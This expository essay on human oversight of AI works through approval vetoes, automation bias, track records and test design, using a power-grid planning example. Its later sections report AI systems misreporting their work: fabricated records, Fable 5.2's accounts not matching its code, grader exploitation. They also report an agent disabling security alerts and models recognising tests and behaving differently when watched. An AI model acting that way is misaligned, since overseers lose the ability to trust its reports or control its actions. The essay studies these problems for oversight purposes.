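Rejecting plans at random lowers the result by about 0.05, while the engineer who tells good plans from bad fairly well raises it by about 0.25. In a year she would reject about 18 good plans and two bad ones. The good plans would have gained 18 units, but the bad ones would have caused two blackouts and lost 100. With these stakes, her veto improves the result as long as she is at least roughly twice as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one.

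Approving everything is profitable only while the share of bad plans stays below *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If 3 per cent were bad, the company would lose 0.53 a night by approving everything, but would gain 0.32 with the same engineer vetoing plans. If 5 per cent were bad, it would lose money even with her help and should stop using the system. Her veto is worth most near the break-even point, where approving everything and rejecting everything earn about the same.

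Telling the engineer to be more careful may not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. An approver who reacts to fainter cues will reject more bad plans but also more good ones. If greater caution led the engineer to reject 80 per cent of bad plans instead of 60, and 20 per cent of good ones instead of 5, her veto would add 0.20 instead of 0.25. To reject more bad plans and fewer good ones, she needs better cues.

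The formula also assumes that she is equally likely to catch minor and serious failures. Suppose half the bad plans cause losses of 10 and half cause losses of 90, so the average is still 50, and she catches all of the minor failures but only a fifth of the serious ones. She still rejects 60 per cent of the bad plans, but her veto adds only 0.09. An approver who spots typing errors but misses unfamiliar failures may contribute little despite a respectable detection rate.

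### The off-switch games

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same result from the machine's side. It models a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person's choice is unrelated to the value of the action, which is the case where *d* equals *f*, waiting gives the robot an average of the values of acting and of being off. Waiting is therefore never better than the better of those two options.

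The result changes if the person is rational, because she permits the action exactly when it benefits her. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. In the grid example, such an approver adds 0.5 a night. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then relax the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. If the robot is confident about what she wants and she often makes mistakes, it can do better by not asking. For example, they say that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

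The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version its code is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely. Running compatible code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5, while 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails without doing damage, with a payoff of −1.

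If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Both do better when the assistant sometimes goes ahead without her, even though she is perfectly rational and knows something it does not. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never waits for approval. In some cases, the AI's best policy is to wait less often when the person knows more.

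These theorems assume that the person and the AI want the same outcome. Nobody can be sure of this, which is much of the reason for having an approver, so a company cannot infer from the theorems that a system with unknown aims should skip approval. But the veto formula does not depend on why a plan is bad. If the engineer cannot recognise plans that serve the wrong aim, she will stop them no more often than good ones.

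But her own observations are usually worth something. News that has not reached the system, such as the telephone report of storm damage, can give her a reason to reject a plan whose logic she cannot follow. Suppose she rejects plans only in such cases, and so rejects 10 per cent of bad plans and 0.1 per cent of good ones. Her veto then adds a modest gain of about 0.05 a night.

### What people achieve

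Experiments on people working with AI suggest that approvers often can't tell good proposals from bad well enough to improve on a good system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

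The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these experiments are fairly close to approval. They are not a pure test of a veto, because participants could usually substitute their own answer.

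Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone only 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

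The veto formula helps to explain the hotel result. A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling a wrong answer makes it right. Overruling about 9 per cent of the AI's answers at random would lower its score from 73 to 69. The participants may have overruled it more often than that, and with better judgment. But right and wrong answers counted equally, and the AI gave 2.7 right answers for every wrong one, so participants had to be 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one just to keep the score from falling. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, they would have to be 99 times as likely. Approvers therefore need to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the system is more accurate, unless its failures are very harmful, as they are on the grid.

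Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so results might differ for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI on its own. AI agents also carried out the review, with only small human checks on their work. Still, the two analyses agree, and they draw on largely separate research. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot establish that dividing the task was the cause.

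Laboratory participants have little at stake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

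A fair comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues used a rota that assigned judges to cases more or less at random. They estimated how defendants with a given risk score behave when free by looking at the judges who released nearly everyone. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

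On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of its usual level. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overruled it at random. For most of the judges, the evidence is consistent with *d* no larger than *f*, even though they were experienced and could read a full report on each defendant.

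The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the others, but they appear to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A court that abolished overrides would lose the better judges' contribution, which does not show up in an average for all judges. However, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which ones should keep the power to override.

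### Approving commands from coding agents

Software developers now make decisions of this kind many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent and suggests that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone cannot establish this, because flawless reviewers would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe.

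Anthropic also measured *d*, the rate at which people reject dangerous commands. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The test did not measure *f*, the rate at which the same people rejected safe commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of requests, and since most requests are probably safe, *f* is unlikely to be much higher than that. If the testers are comparable to ordinary users, people who have already reviewed 50 or more requests reject dangerous commands not much more often than safe ones.

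That comparison is rough because the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command. However, nobody can say how well users tell good plans from bad without knowing which plans were bad.

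The grid operator could borrow the method and occasionally give its engineer a plan with a known fault. This would show whether she notices faults that her colleagues can devise. It would show less about whether she notices the system's own failures, because anyone who understood those well enough to imitate them would not need the test.

### Automation bias

Part of the testers' decline may be due to automation bias, the use of a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) quote this definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and point out that the bias is most likely when a system works well. If the grid plan is bad one night in a hundred, the engineer will meet fewer than four bad plans a year, and on almost all the remaining nights a careful inspection will find nothing. She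 can reasonably attend to other work, but doing so can lead to a habit psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Automation bias is not always harmful. If it halves both *d* and *f*, it halves the veto's benefit or harm. The company loses if the engineer could have told good plans from bad. If she could not, and the system is worth using, she does less damage by approving every plan than by rejecting some at random. The bail judges had the opposite fault of overruling too readily.

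People may also follow a recommendation because it makes one decision safer for them personally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which bail judges did and did not receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which is consistent with it making leniency safer for the judge. More training in vigilance would not remove such an incentive.

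One proposed remedy for the bias is to make the approver think about a case for some time before she makes her final decision. Sterz and colleagues report that this seems to reduce the influence of the system's output on her judgement, though people accept such systems less readily. They also mention withholding the output until she has made up her own mind. The engineer cannot draw up a rival plan in her head, but at five o'clock she could write down which lines worry her and how much spare capacity she expects, and then look for anything in the plan that surprises her. It would take testing to find out whether the plans that surprise her are bad or merely clever.

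### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- *causal power*: she can change the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- *self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it through;
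- *fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires.

Epistemic access is what makes *d* larger than *f*, and it does not require the overseer to understand the plan fully. She can be ignorant of much as long as she knows enough to achieve her aims. A reliable alarm that sounded before most bad plans would give the engineer much of what she needs, even if she could not say why it sounded.

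The other conditions determine whether she can use what she knows. Her veto gives her no causal power if the older planning method no longer works, because rejecting the plan would then leave the grid without one. She may lose self-control, in the relevant sense, through exhaustion or because the work is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Her intentions may not fit the role if the company also judges her on how much the plans save.

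Holding the approver to account can improve her attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also backfire. If the engineer must file a report every time she rejects a plan, she may approve plans she doubts because she cannot explain her doubts. Public scrutiny made the bail judges more cautious but not more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) find that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

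### Delay, deterrence and records

A defender of the engineer's signature could object that it does more than sort plans. Waiting for it slows the process, expecting it may make the people behind the system more careful, and it leaves a record. The formula includes none of these benefits as long as *p* stays fixed.

Delay is useful if relevant news can arrive in the meantime. An hour between the plan and its execution gives the storm report time to reach the control room. But a timer could provide the same delay, and somebody must still recognise that the report matters, so the benefit comes from a later, better-informed decision. Where delay is dangerous, as when a line has already failed, waiting for an uninformed approval only adds to the danger.

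Deterrence could be worth more. If the developers test the system harder because a person has to approve its plans, the share of good plans rises, and each extra percentage point adds about half a unit a night. An engineer who rejects one plan in ten at random loses the company 0.05 units a night. Her presence would make up for that loss if it reduced the share of bad plans from 1 per cent to just under 0.9 per cent. However, random rejections give the developers no reason to improve the system, because she is as likely to reject a better plan as a worse one. They would have to believe that she can tell good plans from bad, or that a later investigation will examine what she signed.

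Approval can also have the opposite effect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hospital in which doctors approve AI diagnoses they cannot explain. Their approval does not make the diagnoses more accurate, but patients may trust them more because a doctor was involved. If the grid software's testers relaxed because a human was involved, and the share of bad plans rose from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the value of approving everything would fall from 0.49 to less than 0.24.

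A record of the approval helps investigators establish which plan took effect, when, and on whose authority. Software can log most of this without a human approver. The engineer can add what she did and did not check, for instance that she simulated the loss of the largest power station but could not assess the reserve in the north-west. Anyone who later relies on her signature can then see how little of the plan she checked.

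## What can a track record show?

Suppose the grid operator has used the planning system for 1,000 nights, and no approved plan has caused a blackout. The engineer still cannot explain the plans, but she now has a track record, meaning the system's past decisions and what people know of their outcomes. A reliabilist, who judges a belief by how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs, would naturally look to this record for grounds to trust the system. How much trust the record supports depends on its length, on whether people noticed the failures, and on whether future nights will resemble those already in it.

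### The rule of three

Let *q* be the chance that a plan fails. Assume that it is the same every night and that the nights are independent, so a failure on one night makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that *n* plans in a row succeed is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck that would occur only 5 per cent of the time, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the one for which (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, and so

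*q* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases without a failure.

For 1,000 plans, the upper bound on the rate of bad plans is 0.3 per cent, though the true rate may be far lower. With the stakes assumed earlier, the operator breaks even when about 2 per cent of plans are bad, so the record supports using the system. About 150 nights without a blackout would have been enough. One blackout in the 1,000 nights would have raised the bound only to about 0.47 per cent.

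The same record is nearly useless for judging the risk of a rarer and worse event. Suppose the operator also fears a plan that wrecks large transformers and leaves a region without power for months, and will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of this on any night. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 3 million clean nights, or about 8,200 years. After 1,000 clean nights, the upper bound on the nightly chance is still 0.3 per cent, 3,000 times what the operator would accept.

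### How long the testing takes

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

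A real fleet will probably kill someone in that distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far it would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent. The developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. A safer system would take even longer. A few million miles could support a claim about injuries, because people report about 70 times as many injuries as deaths.

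Engineers met this problem with ordinary software long before they met it with AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. They describe an observer who begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is

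*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. An engineer with no other evidence should therefore give only even odds that 1,000 clean nights will be followed by 1,000 more. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing, about 114,000 years on one machine.

An observer with good reasons for confidence before the test can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then rests mostly on those reasons rather than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds before testing. Such confidence could come from the developer's history. If all *n* of its earlier products met the required standard, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of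 meeting it. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short, and that assumes it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Repairs and updates shorten the usable record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared in testing. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Frequent faults appear early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and engineers must run the repaired program for a long time to gain confidence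 that it has not.

If the grid system's developer retrained it 100 nights ago, the current version has 100 clean nights and a bound of 3 per cent, which is above break-even. The earlier 900 nights count only as far as someone can show that the retraining did not change the system's behaviour.

The nights may also be less independent than they look. If the weather and demand in each week are so similar that all seven plans succeed or fail together, 1,000 nights amount to about 143 independent cases. The bound is then 2.1 per cent, and the operator can no longer be confident of breaking even.

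### Failures that nobody notices

These calculations assume that somebody notices when a plan fails. Households notice a blackout, but an approver who cannot understand a plan may record a less obvious failure as a success. Suppose people notice only a share *s* of failures. Noticed failures then occur at a rate of *s* × *q*, and a record without any of them limits this product to 3/*n*. The bound on the failure rate itself becomes

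*q* ≈ 3/(*s* × *n*)

| Clean nights | All failures noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 (27 years) | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

If people notice one failure in ten, the operator's 1,000 nights support an upper bound on the failure rate no tighter than 3 per cent. The company may then be losing money on a system with no recorded failures.

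A share that low is quite possible. Suppose a bad plan leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of a major line, and a major line fails on one night in ten. Nine bad plans in ten will pass without incident, and the operator will count them as good. Records are incomplete even on the roads, where failures are easy to recognise. Kalra and Paddock allow for unreported cases by raising the injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and the crash rate from 190 to 382.

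The engineer cannot work out *s*, the share of failures that people notice, from the record, because unnoticed failures leave no entry. She can raise *s* by checking fewer nights more thoroughly. Her colleagues could choose 150 past plans at random and simulate the loss of every major line under each. If these simulations would reveal every failure, finding none gives the same bound on the failure rate as 1,500 ordinary nights with no noticed failures, when people notice one failure in ten. Her colleagues need not understand why the system chose the plans, but they must know which consequences to look for.

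AI systems can also lower *s* by what they report about their own work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's internal audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. In another case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

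An expert reviewer can miss such things too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of tests on Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. When automatic graders marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the code used different numbers from those in the account, and that the difference mattered. A reviewer who relied on the account would have recorded those cases as successes.

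Some harms appear late. If a certain kind of plan overheats transformers and the damage takes two years to show, then only damage from the first 270 of the 1,000 nights would be visible by now, and the bound is 1.1 per cent even if people notice every failure. If the damage takes four years, the record contains no evidence about it. The transformers may then fail close together, after the operator has used hundreds of plans of the same kind.

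Other harms never appear in the record. A plan that costs more than necessary looks like any other successful plan unless somebody works out a cheaper one. For such a failure *s* is zero, so no number of clean nights can bound how often it happens.

### When conditions change

A track record is evidence about the conditions that produced it. If severe storms occur on 1 per cent of nights, the 1,000 nights include about ten with storms. Success on all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in storms. The engineer will most want to rely on the record during a storm, but the overall bound of 0.3 per cent holds only while storms remain as rare as before.

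Engineers can sometimes allow for harsher conditions by building in a margin. A bridge that has carried twice its expected load will probably carry the expected one, because its behaviour changes smoothly with load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this smoothness. One combination of inputs can cause a failure even though every nearby combination works, so success under heavy strain does not guarantee success under light strain. They also report that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that no method existed for predicting reliability in one environment from tests in another.

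The arrival of more capable systems also changes the conditions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety, because each new system may carry more risk than the last. This argument depends on the risk actually rising. Anthropic's assessment, which thezvi quotes, offers some support because it describes the alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.8 as very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

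### Systems that recognise a test

A change of conditions is hardest to detect when the system itself responds to being watched. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the planner is unsound in a particular way: it produces safe plans in tests and dangerous ones in some real situations. Assume that a sound planner passes every test, and let *x* be the chance that an unsound one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the planner is unsound, once it has passed, is

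0.05*x*/(0.05*x* + 0.95)

If the tests cannot expose the fault, sound and unsound planners will produce the same results, so *x* is 1 and the probability stays at 5 per cent however many tests are run. If each test independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, *x* after 100 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the probability falls to about 1.9 per cent. Two tests that each had an even chance of exposing it would reduce the probability further, to 1.3 per cent. The operator should therefore put more effort into designing tests that are likely to expose the fault than into running more tests.

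Such a fault need not involve any plan to deceive. A system trained largely on simulated nights might have learned habits that work only in the simulator. But the calculation matters most for systems that can tell a test from real use, and many language models now can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 times in 100, depending on the model, compared with 50 for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within months.

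Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Researchers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, but this misses any recognition that the model does not write down. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which found such remarks extremely rare in its tasks, treats its count as a lower bound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined internal activity instead and found that it differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models.

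Whether recognition changes behaviour is less clear. peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent in Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent in the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results very tentative. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers directly manipulated models' awareness of a test, and the effects varied in size and direction.

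An OpenAI study from November 2026, which Infobae describes, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real coding sessions. The models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though their reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones. Their success depended on what they took the test to be measuring. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose, but only 23 per cent of the time when it mistook the exercise for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. People usually fear that recognising a test makes a system look better than it is. The result suggests that it can also make a system look worse, though the test and real cases were only approximately matched.

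In either case the test measures behaviour under conditions that differ from those of real use. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which mentions the case, calls such recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

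The grid planner receives weather forecasts and network data, which may contain fewer clues that it is being tested than a conversation would, but simulated demand might still be smoother than real demand. A record of real operation could also mislead, because a planner that behaved differently only on rare, high-stakes nights could run for 1,000 ordinary nights without revealing this.

### Planting cases with known answers

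The operator might plant known faults to test the engineer's attention, and this is also the best direct way to estimate *s*. Suppose staff mix reports on 50 faulty plans into the reports that reviewers examine, and the reviewers find five of the faulty plans. The estimate of *s* is 0.1, but with such a small sample the true share could be as low as 0.04, which would raise the bound for 1,000 nights from 3 to 7.5 per cent. The share could be even lower for the system's own failures, which staff may be unable to imitate.

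Planted cases can also test the system. A tester might give the planner a chance to meet its cost target by ignoring a safety limit. The correct choice is obvious even when the rest of the plan is not, so the operator would learn a great deal from one failure. A run of successes is harder to interpret if the system can recognise the trap. Fable 5.2 cheated hardly at all in most of peralice's planted tests, but when peralice gave it a programming task from an ordinary benchmark, it exploited unplanted flaws in the scoring. peralice provisionally thinks the model overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on the planted tasks.

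More realistic test cases help for a while. The operator could have the system plan for past nights using the original data, provided the developer had not trained it on those nights. However, Infobae reports that OpenAI warns models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Newer models may also recognize an artificial environment that earlier ones took for real, so testers have to keep rebuilding their tests.

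### Extrapolating to rare failures

A test of 1,000 cases will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, but it may contain signs that such a failure is likely. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for these signs by estimating this chance, which they call the question's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it either by asking the question many times or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular dangerous answer.

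They then take the ten riskiest of the *m* test questions, those with the highest elicitation probabilities. They plot each probability *p*, transformed to −ln(−ln *p*), against the logarithm of the number of questions it would take, on average, to find one at least that risky. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. They extend the line to forecast how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

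Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then produce a dangerous answer about one time in 60, even though a developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

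Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an unsafe system. The forecasts covered sets of questions at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and real use can exceed a test by much more.

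Later work estimates the probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from a deliberately unsafe model that often gives harmful ones, then weight each answer by how likely the model under study is to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

These methods reduce the number of cases an operator needs, but the other difficulties remain. Jones and colleagues assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and did not study what happens when conditions change. Elicitation probabilities would also be misleadingly low for a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test. Most importantly, somebody has to recognise a bad output. The researchers knew what dangerous instructions looked like and could search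 for a telltale word such as "bleach". The grid engineers could search for plans that overload a line, but not for a kind of failure they cannot describe.

### Raising the stakes gradually

An operator that cannot wait for a long record can begin where failures are cheap. If a good plan gains one unit and a bad plan loses *L*, the company breaks even at a failure rate of 1/(1 + *L*). Setting this equal to the bound 3/(*s* × *n*) gives the largest loss that a clean record can support:

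*L* = (*s* × *n*)/3 − 1

If people notice every failure, 30 nights without an observed failure justify risking a loss of up to 9 units, 150 nights justify 49 units, and 1,000 nights justify about 332. If people notice only one failure in ten, 1,000 nights justify risking only about 32 units, which is less than the 50-unit blackout in the grid example. The operator could therefore start with one small region that has plenty of spare capacity and add others as the record grows.

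Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar policy of improving products in small steps and using each version long enough to build a convincing record. This has worked for conventional machines, but it requires the effects of each step to be simple and well understood. A planner that has served five regions separately may fail when it has to coordinate them, because power can flow between regions in ways that no single region's record covers. Small-scale success also wouldn't expose a system that behaves differently when the stakes are high. Starting small would still limit the damage from early failures.

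The operator can also limit how much depends on the planner. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate safety mechanisms. On the grid, simple automatic switches could disconnect overloaded equipment whatever the plan required. If the planner produces a catastrophic plan on at most 0.3 per cent of nights, and the switches fail to stop such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, the combined rate is at most about three in 10 million, within the operator's limit of one in a million. This multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, so the switches must not rely on the planner's data or software. Engineers would need about 30,000 successful trials to establish the figure for the switches, but they could run them on a workbench with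 equipment they understand.

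## Can people check a result they could not have produced?

A track record describes the planning system's plans in general. The grid engineer could also check tonight's plan directly, even though she could not have written it, because checking a result is often much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a few minutes by confirming that the solver kept the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. This check works whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied the answer.

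Computer scientists do not know how far this advantage extends. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes P versus NP, the best-known open problem in the field, as the question of whether solutions that are easy to check are also easy to find. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.

Some claims also seem to have no quick check. A finished sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, but there may be no equally short proof that a very large puzzle has none. The engineer's software can quickly confirm that a plan keeps every power line within its limit, but it may need far longer to confirm that no cheaper plan would keep them within their limits.

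### Freivalds's test

Checking an answer can take less work than finding it, even when finding it requires only a lot of arithmetic. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices means combining every row of the first with every column of the second. The standard method takes a trillion multiplications for two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each.

Suppose a machine reports that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test such a report without multiplying *A* by *B*:

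1. Toss a coin for each column of *C*, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call this list of random digits *r*.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Compare the two answers. If they differ, *C* is wrong.

For a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine reports 51 in place of 50. Two coins can fall in four ways:

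| Coin tosses *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The test finds the error half the time, and it catches any wrong product, of any size, at least half the time. To see why, let *D* be the difference between the correct product and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* contains some number *d* that is not zero. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one for *d*'s column, and the sum for *d*'s row so far is *s*. If the last coin lands tails, the row's total is *s*, and if it lands heads, the total is *s* + *d*. These totals cannot both be zero, so at least one of the last coin's two outcomes exposes the error.

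A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If the checker tosses new coins each round, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Each round multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, so 20 rounds on the large tables take about 6 billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the work of computing the product.

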